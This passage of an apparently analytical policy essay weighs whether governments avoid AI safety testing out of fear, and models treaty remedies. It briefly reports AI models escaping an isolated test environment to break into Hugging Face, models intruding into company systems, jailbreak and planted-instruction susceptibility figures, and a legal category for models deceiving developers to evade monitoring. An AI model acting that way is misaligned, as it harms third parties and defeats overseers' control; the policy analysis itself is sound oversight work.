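Fear of adverse results might have contributed, since testing first would let US authorities learn of any serious fault before the British did and prepare a response. But this kind of fear leads a government to test early and control who else finds out. A government practising strategic ignorance would not have wanted to run its own tests, and would have wanted to keep the British out permanently.

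On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed the request, so developers could again give the British institute early access. Reuters' account, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), had no immediate confirmation from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. If the report is right, officials gave up their control over British testing within about three weeks of the reported request. That would be surprising if they had been seriously worried about what the British would find, although pressure from an ally could have changed their minds.

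### What would show that fear was the reason?

The best evidence would be internal advice, such as an official writing that the government shouldn't test a model because Congress could demand the results. No such document is public. The Protect Democracy lawsuit is unlikely to produce one, because in September the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining an information clearing house, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the scheme. Even a complete victory might not reveal why officials exempted open models.

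If a government reduced its testing soon after accepting a duty to report the results, fear of exposure would become a more likely explanation. The US exemption does not fit this pattern. Officials announced it in August, before the United States and China agreed in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and before a presidential task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. Both arrangements also cover incidents rather than test results.

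Officials might have seen those changes coming, but nothing in the reports suggests that they did. There is also no clear reduction in the US institute's budget to explain, and Transformer reports that a bill in Congress would raise its funding to $20 million. The next year or two will offer a better chance to check for this effect, by seeing whether governments test less now that they have begun to agree on reporting.

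A government that feared results about its own industry might test foreign models but not domestic ones. The US institute's published work seems at first to fit this pattern. In 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the evaluation made it clear that "American AI dominates".

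But the institute also tests American models, including unreleased ones with their safeguards removed. According to Ramkumar, the classified programme covers only American models. The difference between foreign and domestic models is therefore in what the government publishes. This may be partly because Trump's AI Action Plan directs the institute to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The institute's official aims, as presented by NIST (2026) in March, include tracking competition with China and helping foreign countries adopt American AI. These aims give it an obvious reason to publicize the faults of Chinese models and say less about American ones.

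That would be selective disclosure, like the drug companies' treatment of their antidepressant trials. Even as a theory of concealment, it fits poorly with the June halt, which seems to have stopped reports on Chinese models too. A government that only wanted to hide American faults could have let those reports continue.

### Governments that tested anyway

The US government acted on the dangers of American models in 2026. According to Transformer, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The US institute seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

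The action against Anthropic is weaker evidence than the delay to GPT-5.6. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in March, so some officials may have welcomed bad news about its models. OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the government. In both cases, officials accepted harm to American industry that they could have avoided by ignoring the danger.

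The August programme is further evidence that officials were willing to risk bad results. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer systems. Officials then completed the programme, which was meant to test closed models for hacking abilities, and expected it to apply to both companies. The tests could have revealed more bad news about hacking, which the public was already worried about.

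OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that the US institute found. OpenAI later let the British institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, so an institute that finds faults doesn't necessarily lose its access.

Britain has less to fear from these results, however. According to the Stanford figures that Lee and Hedlin cite, American developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers released one. When the British institute finds a fault, it is nearly always in another country's product, so its record doesn't show that a government will readily publish faults in its own industry's models. Britain has a different reason for caution, because developers give it access voluntarily and can stop. The dispute in September showed how quickly that could happen, though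 there is no sign that the institute's findings caused it.

### What the evidence allows about motive

No government is publicly known to have refused to test an AI system because it feared the result. Most of the American decisions restricted who could see results or rules, or who could test first, while the government continued to test. Only one of them, the exemption for open-weight models, took models out of a testing programme, and industrial policy explains it at least as well as fear does. That exemption may have prevented few tests, since the US institute is not reported to be barred from evaluating open models under its own arrangements.

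The lack of a proven case is only slightly reassuring, because officials who avoided a test out of fear would have no reason to say so and could give the same public explanations about innovation and national security. The people most likely to know whether fear played a part in the exemption are those who attended the discussions before the August meeting, and none of them has publicly explained the decision.

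## Which treaty rules would keep states testing?

A treaty on AI safety can require a state to act when it obtains a test result, when something goes wrong, when it builds a certain kind of system, or when an outsider asks to test that system. The choice matters because a government that would rather not know the results can avoid obtaining them more easily than it can avoid having a system. Most existing rules of these kinds apply to companies, but a treaty could copy them.

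### Reporting results

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to give the US government the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to see how people could misuse it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the duty initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. It was almost purely a duty to report. Companies didn't have to run any red-team tests, as a commentary in DC Journal pointed out, so a company that ran none had no results to report.

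The order placed stricter requirements on the government itself. According to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, the Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Secretary then had to send the president recommendations, including on requirements for safety evaluations.

The 2023 order might have led to a duty to test, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A later order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. The 2023 order had lasted less than fifteen months, hardly long enough to show whether its reporting duty made developers test less.

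Kolt and colleagues expect such duties to improve safety. They argue that if developers must report their evaluation results, outsiders can check their claims, and careless developers will have to invest more in safety. This is plausible if outsiders expect results from every developer and distrust any that has none. In the worked example, though, partners who see no result conclude only that the ministry hasn't tested, and they still trust it.

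Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, discuss a case closer to the worked example. They warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum requirements for those assessments, the company has an incentive to skip them or do them less rigorously. Like the models, this warning is based on reasoning about incentives, not on measurement.

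### Reporting incidents

A duty to report incidents gives a party less control over whether it has something to report. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, contrasts incident reports with rules that let firms assess their own risks. Firms have less discretion over incident reports because an actual event triggers them.

In the worked example, suppose the ministry must report incidents but not test results, and its partners infer nothing from its silence. Testing and quietly repairing any fault is then worth 11.1 to the ministry. If it doesn't test, a fault may cause an incident, which would lose it all its partners' trust. If each fault has a one in ten chance of doing so, not testing is worth 9.8 instead of 10. The duty to report incidents therefore gives the ministry slightly more reason to test.

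But much depends on which incidents count. The laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) use the same definition of "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four types require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

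An incident in July 2026 showed how narrow the state laws' reporting requirements are. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Arnold and Llerena think the laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report this, because nobody was physically injured, the financial damage was limited, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had deceived anyone. Even a mandatory report would have needed little more than the date and a short summary.

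Arnold and Llerena want the laws to cover unexpected events and security failures that haven't yet caused harm. Gailmard and colleagues would start more narrowly, requiring reports of severe incidents and keeping reports of lesser ones voluntary, because broad or vague requirements can discourage participation or overwhelm an agency with poor reports.

A broad definition could also discourage testing if tests cause incidents, as an OpenAI test did at Hugging Face. With the numbers above, the ministry would stop testing if each test had more than a 13 percent chance of causing an incident that made it lose all its partners' trust. The exception for evaluations designed to produce deception protects some tests, but OpenAI hadn't designed its test to produce an attack on a real company.

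A party can also fail to notice its own incidents. Gailmard and colleagues describe a 2022 US cybersecurity law that gives companies 72 hours to report an incident after they become aware of it. A company with poor monitoring may never become aware of one. Constructive knowledge would help by starting the 72 hours when a careful company would have noticed the incident.

### The channel between the United States and China

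The closest international version is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. The earlier US proposal concerned incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

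US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the US-China channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) ("The US and China are creating a direct channel on artificial intelligence"), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. He also said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

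Neither statement describes a duty to test, and the wording about the channel suggests that reporting is optional. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) add nothing about the channel. China's account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

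As described so far, the channel gives neither government a new reason to avoid tests, because a test result wouldn't trigger a report unless the test went badly wrong, but it doesn't give them much reason to test either. The exchange of testing methods may encourage testing more, by making tests cheaper or easier to compare.

### Requiring tests and admitting outsiders

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies to evaluate any general-purpose model with "systemic risk" that they offer in the EU, whether or not they already have a result or an incident to report. The evaluations must use standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, and they must include documented adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Office can request the company's evaluation results,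 and fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act binds companies, not governments, and the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A treaty modelled on the Act would therefore have to specify which public bodies must test, and it might still leave out the agencies with the most capable testers.

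The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, if the company's information isn't sufficient. Kolt and colleagues cite aviation as a precedent for such access, since regulators can conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. The US order of June 2026 is much weaker because it leaves testing voluntary, as CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access and Assessment* notes.

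| What triggers the duty | Example | Can a party comply without looking for faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a test result | 2023 US executive order, since revoked | Yes |
| An incident | California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes, but a fault may cause an incident anyway |
| An incident, with details unsettled | US-China channel | Yes |
| Having a system of a certain kind | Article 55 of the EU AI Act | No, though it may choose weak tests |
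| A request from an outside tester | Evaluations by the EU's AI Office | Yes, but it can't stop others from looking |

A treaty can also keep the duty to report results and change the incentives around it. In the worked example, a ministry under that duty gets 9.1 if it tests and 10 if it doesn't, so a remedy has to make up the difference of 0.9.

### Softening the reaction to a fault

Partners could react less harshly when a government reports a fault. Let B be the value to the ministry of the trust it keeps after such a report, which we have so far assumed to be zero. The chance of a fault is one in five, so testing is worth 9.1 + 0.2B. The ministry would test if this is more than 10, which requires B to be above 4.5. For instance, if partners restricted only the model's hacking tools instead of the whole model, the ministry might keep trust worth 5, and it would test.

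Help with repairs can have the same effect, as subsidized vaccine did for countries that reported meningitis. In the example, the help would need to be worth more than 4.5. Confidentiality can also have this effect. If the ministry reports to a small international office that tells nobody else, it loses its partners' trust only if the report leaks. The ministry then keeps more than 4.5 on average as long as the chance of a leak is below 55 percent, the same limit as for a secret test without the duty.

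Aviation provides a precedent. Pilots and others can report safety problems to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the aviation regulator. Gailmard and colleagues say its protections include immunity from enforcement measures such as suspension of a flying certificate. The public sees only anonymized reports.

The main objection to a gentle reaction to reported faults is that it may protect negligence. A ministry that tests its systems loses trust worth 10 for every fault it reports, so it loses 1 more on average when a system is ten percentage points more likely to have a fault. If the ministry keeps 5 of that 10 after a report, the average extra loss falls to 0.5, and it has only half as much reason to make sure that developers build safe systems in the first place.

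The aviation system limits this problem by excluding crimes, accidents and deliberate violations from its immunity. A treaty could similarly protect a government that reports a fault before release and repairs it, but not one that knowingly releases a faulty system. Treaty partners would then have to find out what the government knew and when, which is difficult between states.

Governments in a treaty would also find it harder to keep a promise not to penalize a state that reports a fault. The aviation regulator decides whether to suspend a pilot, so it can credibly promise not to. A government that learns of a threat to its own networks may react strongly whatever it agreed beforehand, just as many countries restricted trade and travel during epidemics against WHO's advice. Anonymity wouldn't help much either. There are many thousands of pilots, but so few countries build leading AI models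 that partners could often guess which one had reported a fault.

Softening also works badly for systems that partners already consider very safe. If partners put the chance of safety at 0.95, B would have to exceed 12. That is more than the ministry's trust was worth before the test, so partners would have to reward the ministry for finding a fault.

### Putting a price on untested systems

A treaty could penalize a government for every system it releases without a test. The penalty might be a fee, a delay at the border or a stricter limit on sales. In the worked example, any penalty above 0.9 makes the ministry prefer an accurate test to none. That is far less than the 10 it would lose if partners rejected untested systems outright. For a system with a 0.95 chance of being safe, a penalty just over 0.6 is enough. Because the penalty applies to every untested system, its effect doesn't weaken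 when faults are rare, as the effect of a softer reaction would.

Kolt and colleagues suggest a reward that could work in much the same way, where only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from the others. Between states, access to other governments' findings would have to be worth more than 0.9 to the ministry. Access would also have to depend on testing, because otherwise a government with no results could join without contributing anything. But this would deny safety information to states that don't test, which may need it most.

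American drug law is a stricter precedent. More than 100 people died in the 1930s after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which was sold without any safety testing. As Gailmard and colleagues recount, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to provide evidence of a drug's safety before selling it, so a company could no longer avoid finding out whether its drug was safe and still sell it. This fits the 1984 figures, in which drugs were much better tested than ordinary chemicals.

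The objection to such rules is that they punish states that can't test. Suppose a test would cost a poorer country 3 instead of 0.5 because it has no testing institute. Testing would then be worth 6.6 to it, which is 3.4 less than not testing. It would pay a charge of 1 rather than test, and only a charge above 3.4 would change its decision. If richer countries paid 2.5 towards the test, a charge of 1 would be enough.

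### Safeguards when nobody can rule out a danger

Some developers already treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter protections against theft and misuse, although it hadn't established that the model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It said it couldn't clearly rule this out the way it had for earlier models. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent because of biological and chemical risks.

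Both companies had tested their models, so their practice covers unclear results and not a complete lack of tests. A treaty could go further and require safeguards on any system until a test rules out the danger. Suppose the safeguards cost the ministry g and prevent as much harm as a repair would. Without a test, the ministry then gets

10 + (0.2 × 8) − g = 11.6 − g.

Without testing, the ministry gets less than the 9.1 it would get with testing only if the safeguards' cost, g, is above 2.5. A charge of 0.9 was enough to make it test before, but safeguards have to cost more because they also prevent harm worth 1.6 on average. If they cost less than 2.5, the ministry prefers not to test, but there is less reason to object because the public gets the same protection anyway.

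This conclusion depends on the safeguards working against a danger that nobody has measured. If the safeguards prevent only half the harm, the ministry stays ignorant as long as they cost less than 1.7, and the other half of the harm remains. Safeguards are especially doubtful for models that anyone can download. The text of the 2023 order on GovInfo mentions their removal as a substantial risk for these models. A treaty might then have to delay the model's release instead, which would be much more expensive for its developer.

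The rule could also make the safeguards permanent, because a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe and there may be no test that satisfies the treaty. The ministry would then have to pay for the safeguards whether or not it tested, so testing would no longer save it money.

### Keeping required tests from being empty

A treaty can require a test and penalize failure to run it, which works like the charge on untested systems. Both encourage weak tests, because the ministry gets 9.5 from a test that can't find anything but only 9.1 from an accurate one.

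Someone therefore has to judge the test as well as confirm that it took place. An empty test stops being attractive if the expected penalty for it is above 0.4. If reviewers recognize one empty test in four, the penalty itself has to exceed 1.6. Judging the tests was easier for mad cow disease because there was an established laboratory method.

If a treaty names specific tests, developers may train their models to pass them, and new dangers may appear that the tests don't cover. Gailmard and colleagues recommend periodic reviews and expiry dates for AI reporting rules, and required tests would need something similar. Treaties tend to change slowly. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for updating its lists of controlled chemicals, but its members first added new ones in 2019, twenty-two years after the treaty took effect. AI tests can become outdated in months, so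 a treaty might do better to let a technical body revise them without asking every member.

Another way to avoid empty tests is to require testing without requiring reports, as the law on weapons reviews does. If ℓ is again the chance that an adverse result leaks, a secret test that catches a fraction d of faults is worth

9.5 + 0.2d × (8 − 10ℓ).

This rises with d as long as ℓ is below 0.8, so the ministry wants its compulsory test to be accurate. It would test voluntarily if ℓ were below 0.55, so the duty changes its decision only when ℓ is between 0.55 and 0.8. The disadvantage is that partners learn about a fault only if it leaks, and they can't easily check whether the ministry has tested.

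### Letting outsiders test

A ministry has less reason to avoid a test if someone else will find the fault anyway. Suppose outside testers would expose a fault with probability e, but only after release, too late to prevent the harm. Not testing is then worth 10 − 2e, and testing is worth 9.1. If e is above 0.45, the ministry would rather test and find the fault in time to repair it, even though it has to report it.

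The result changes if outsiders test before release. The ministry can still repair any fault they find, so not testing is worth

10 − 2e + (0.2 × 8 × e) = 10 − 0.4e.

Even if outsiders find every fault, the ministry gets 9.6 by leaving the testing to them and 9.1 by running the test itself, because running the test reduces what it gets by 0.5.

As with the ministry trusted at 0.4, a mediocre outside test can then replace a good one. If outsiders find half of all faults after release, the ministry runs its own accurate test and finds all of them. If they find half before release, the ministry doesn't test, and the other half go unnoticed. For any particular fault, an early warning is still much better than a late one, and a treaty body could hardly withhold one to get governments to test, so a treaty that offers early outside tests needs good testers.

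The ministry might still test first if waiting for the outsiders made repairs less effective. If the outsiders find every fault, the ministry runs its own test only if waiting would reduce the harm a repair prevents by more than about 31 percent.

The main objection to outside testers is that they may discover military secrets. A test of hacking ability shows partners what they need to defend against, but also what the host country's intelligence services may be able to do with the same model. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention raise a similar problem. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member country. The host may restrict what inspectors see, such as by covering equipment and logging off computers, but it must then try to show in other ways that it is complying.

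No member demanded such an inspection in the treaty's first twenty-five years, although inspectors regularly visited declared sites. Governments may find scheduled visits easier to accept than visits that begin with an accusation. For AI, inspectors could run agreed tests on the host's computers and take away only the scores. They would also need a way to confirm that the host hadn't substituted a weaker or better-behaved model for the one it uses.

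If such a visit reveals secrets worth 2 to the host, the host loses that 2 whether or not it has run its own test first. The loss doesn't affect whether the ministry tests, but it may stop the government from joining the treaty.

### Comparing and combining the remedies

The table applies when the duty to report results is in force and the ministry's own test is accurate. A required test and a charge need the same amount of money at stake, but partners enforce them differently.

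| Remedy | Ministry tests if its system has a 0.8 chance of being safe and... | If that chance is 0.95 | Precedent | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required test | The expected penalty for not testing is above 0.9 | Above 0.6 | Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Invites weak tests |
| Softer reaction, confidentiality or aid | It keeps more than 4.5 after reporting a fault | More than 12 | Aviation safety reports | May shelter negligence |
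| Charge on untested systems | The charge is above 0.9 | Above 0.6 | 1938 US drug law | Punishes states that can't test |
| Safeguards until a test rules out the danger | They cost more than 2.5 | More than 1 | Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 | May become permanent |
| Outside tests after release | They expose a fault with probability above 0.45 | Never | Challenge inspections | May reveal military capability |
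| Outside tests before release | Never | Never | Inspections of new aircraft technology | May replace better tests by the state |

No single remedy solves every problem, but combining small amounts of two can work where neither would alone. Suppose partners let the ministry keep 3 after it reports a fault, and charge it 0.4 for an untested system. The ministry then gets 9.6 without a test, 9.5 with an empty test and 9.7 with an accurate one, so it chooses the accurate test. The charge discourages it from skipping the test, while the softer reaction to a fault discourages it from running an empty one, because with B above 2 it gains by finding a fault.

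Outside tests combine with a charge in a similar way. If outsiders expose 30 percent of faults after release and the charge is again 0.4, the ministry gets 9.0 without a test, 8.9 with an empty one and 9.1 with an accurate one. Exposing 30 percent of faults would not alone make the ministry test, but it makes an empty test risky because outsiders may find what the test missed.

Cheaper tests help too. If the accurate test were free, the ministry would still get only 9.6 by testing, so removing the cost wouldn't be enough to persuade it. But it would then test if it could keep only 2 after a fault, faced a charge of only 0.4, or faced a 20 percent chance of late exposure. Governments could lower the cost by sharing methods, as Bessent expects the United States and China to do.

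States also have to agree to join. Outside a treaty, the ministry gets 11.1 if its partners infer nothing from its silence and 9.1 if they treat silence as bad news. A treaty that makes it test accurately and report everything also gives it 9.1, so it would lose 2 by joining if partners infer nothing from silence, and lose nothing if they treat silence as bad news. If partners let it keep 3 after a fault, it gets 9.7 inside the treaty. A government whose silence is treated as bad news would then gain 0.6 by joining. One whose partners infer nothing from silence would still lose 1.4 and would need some other benefit, such as access to its partners' markets or test results.
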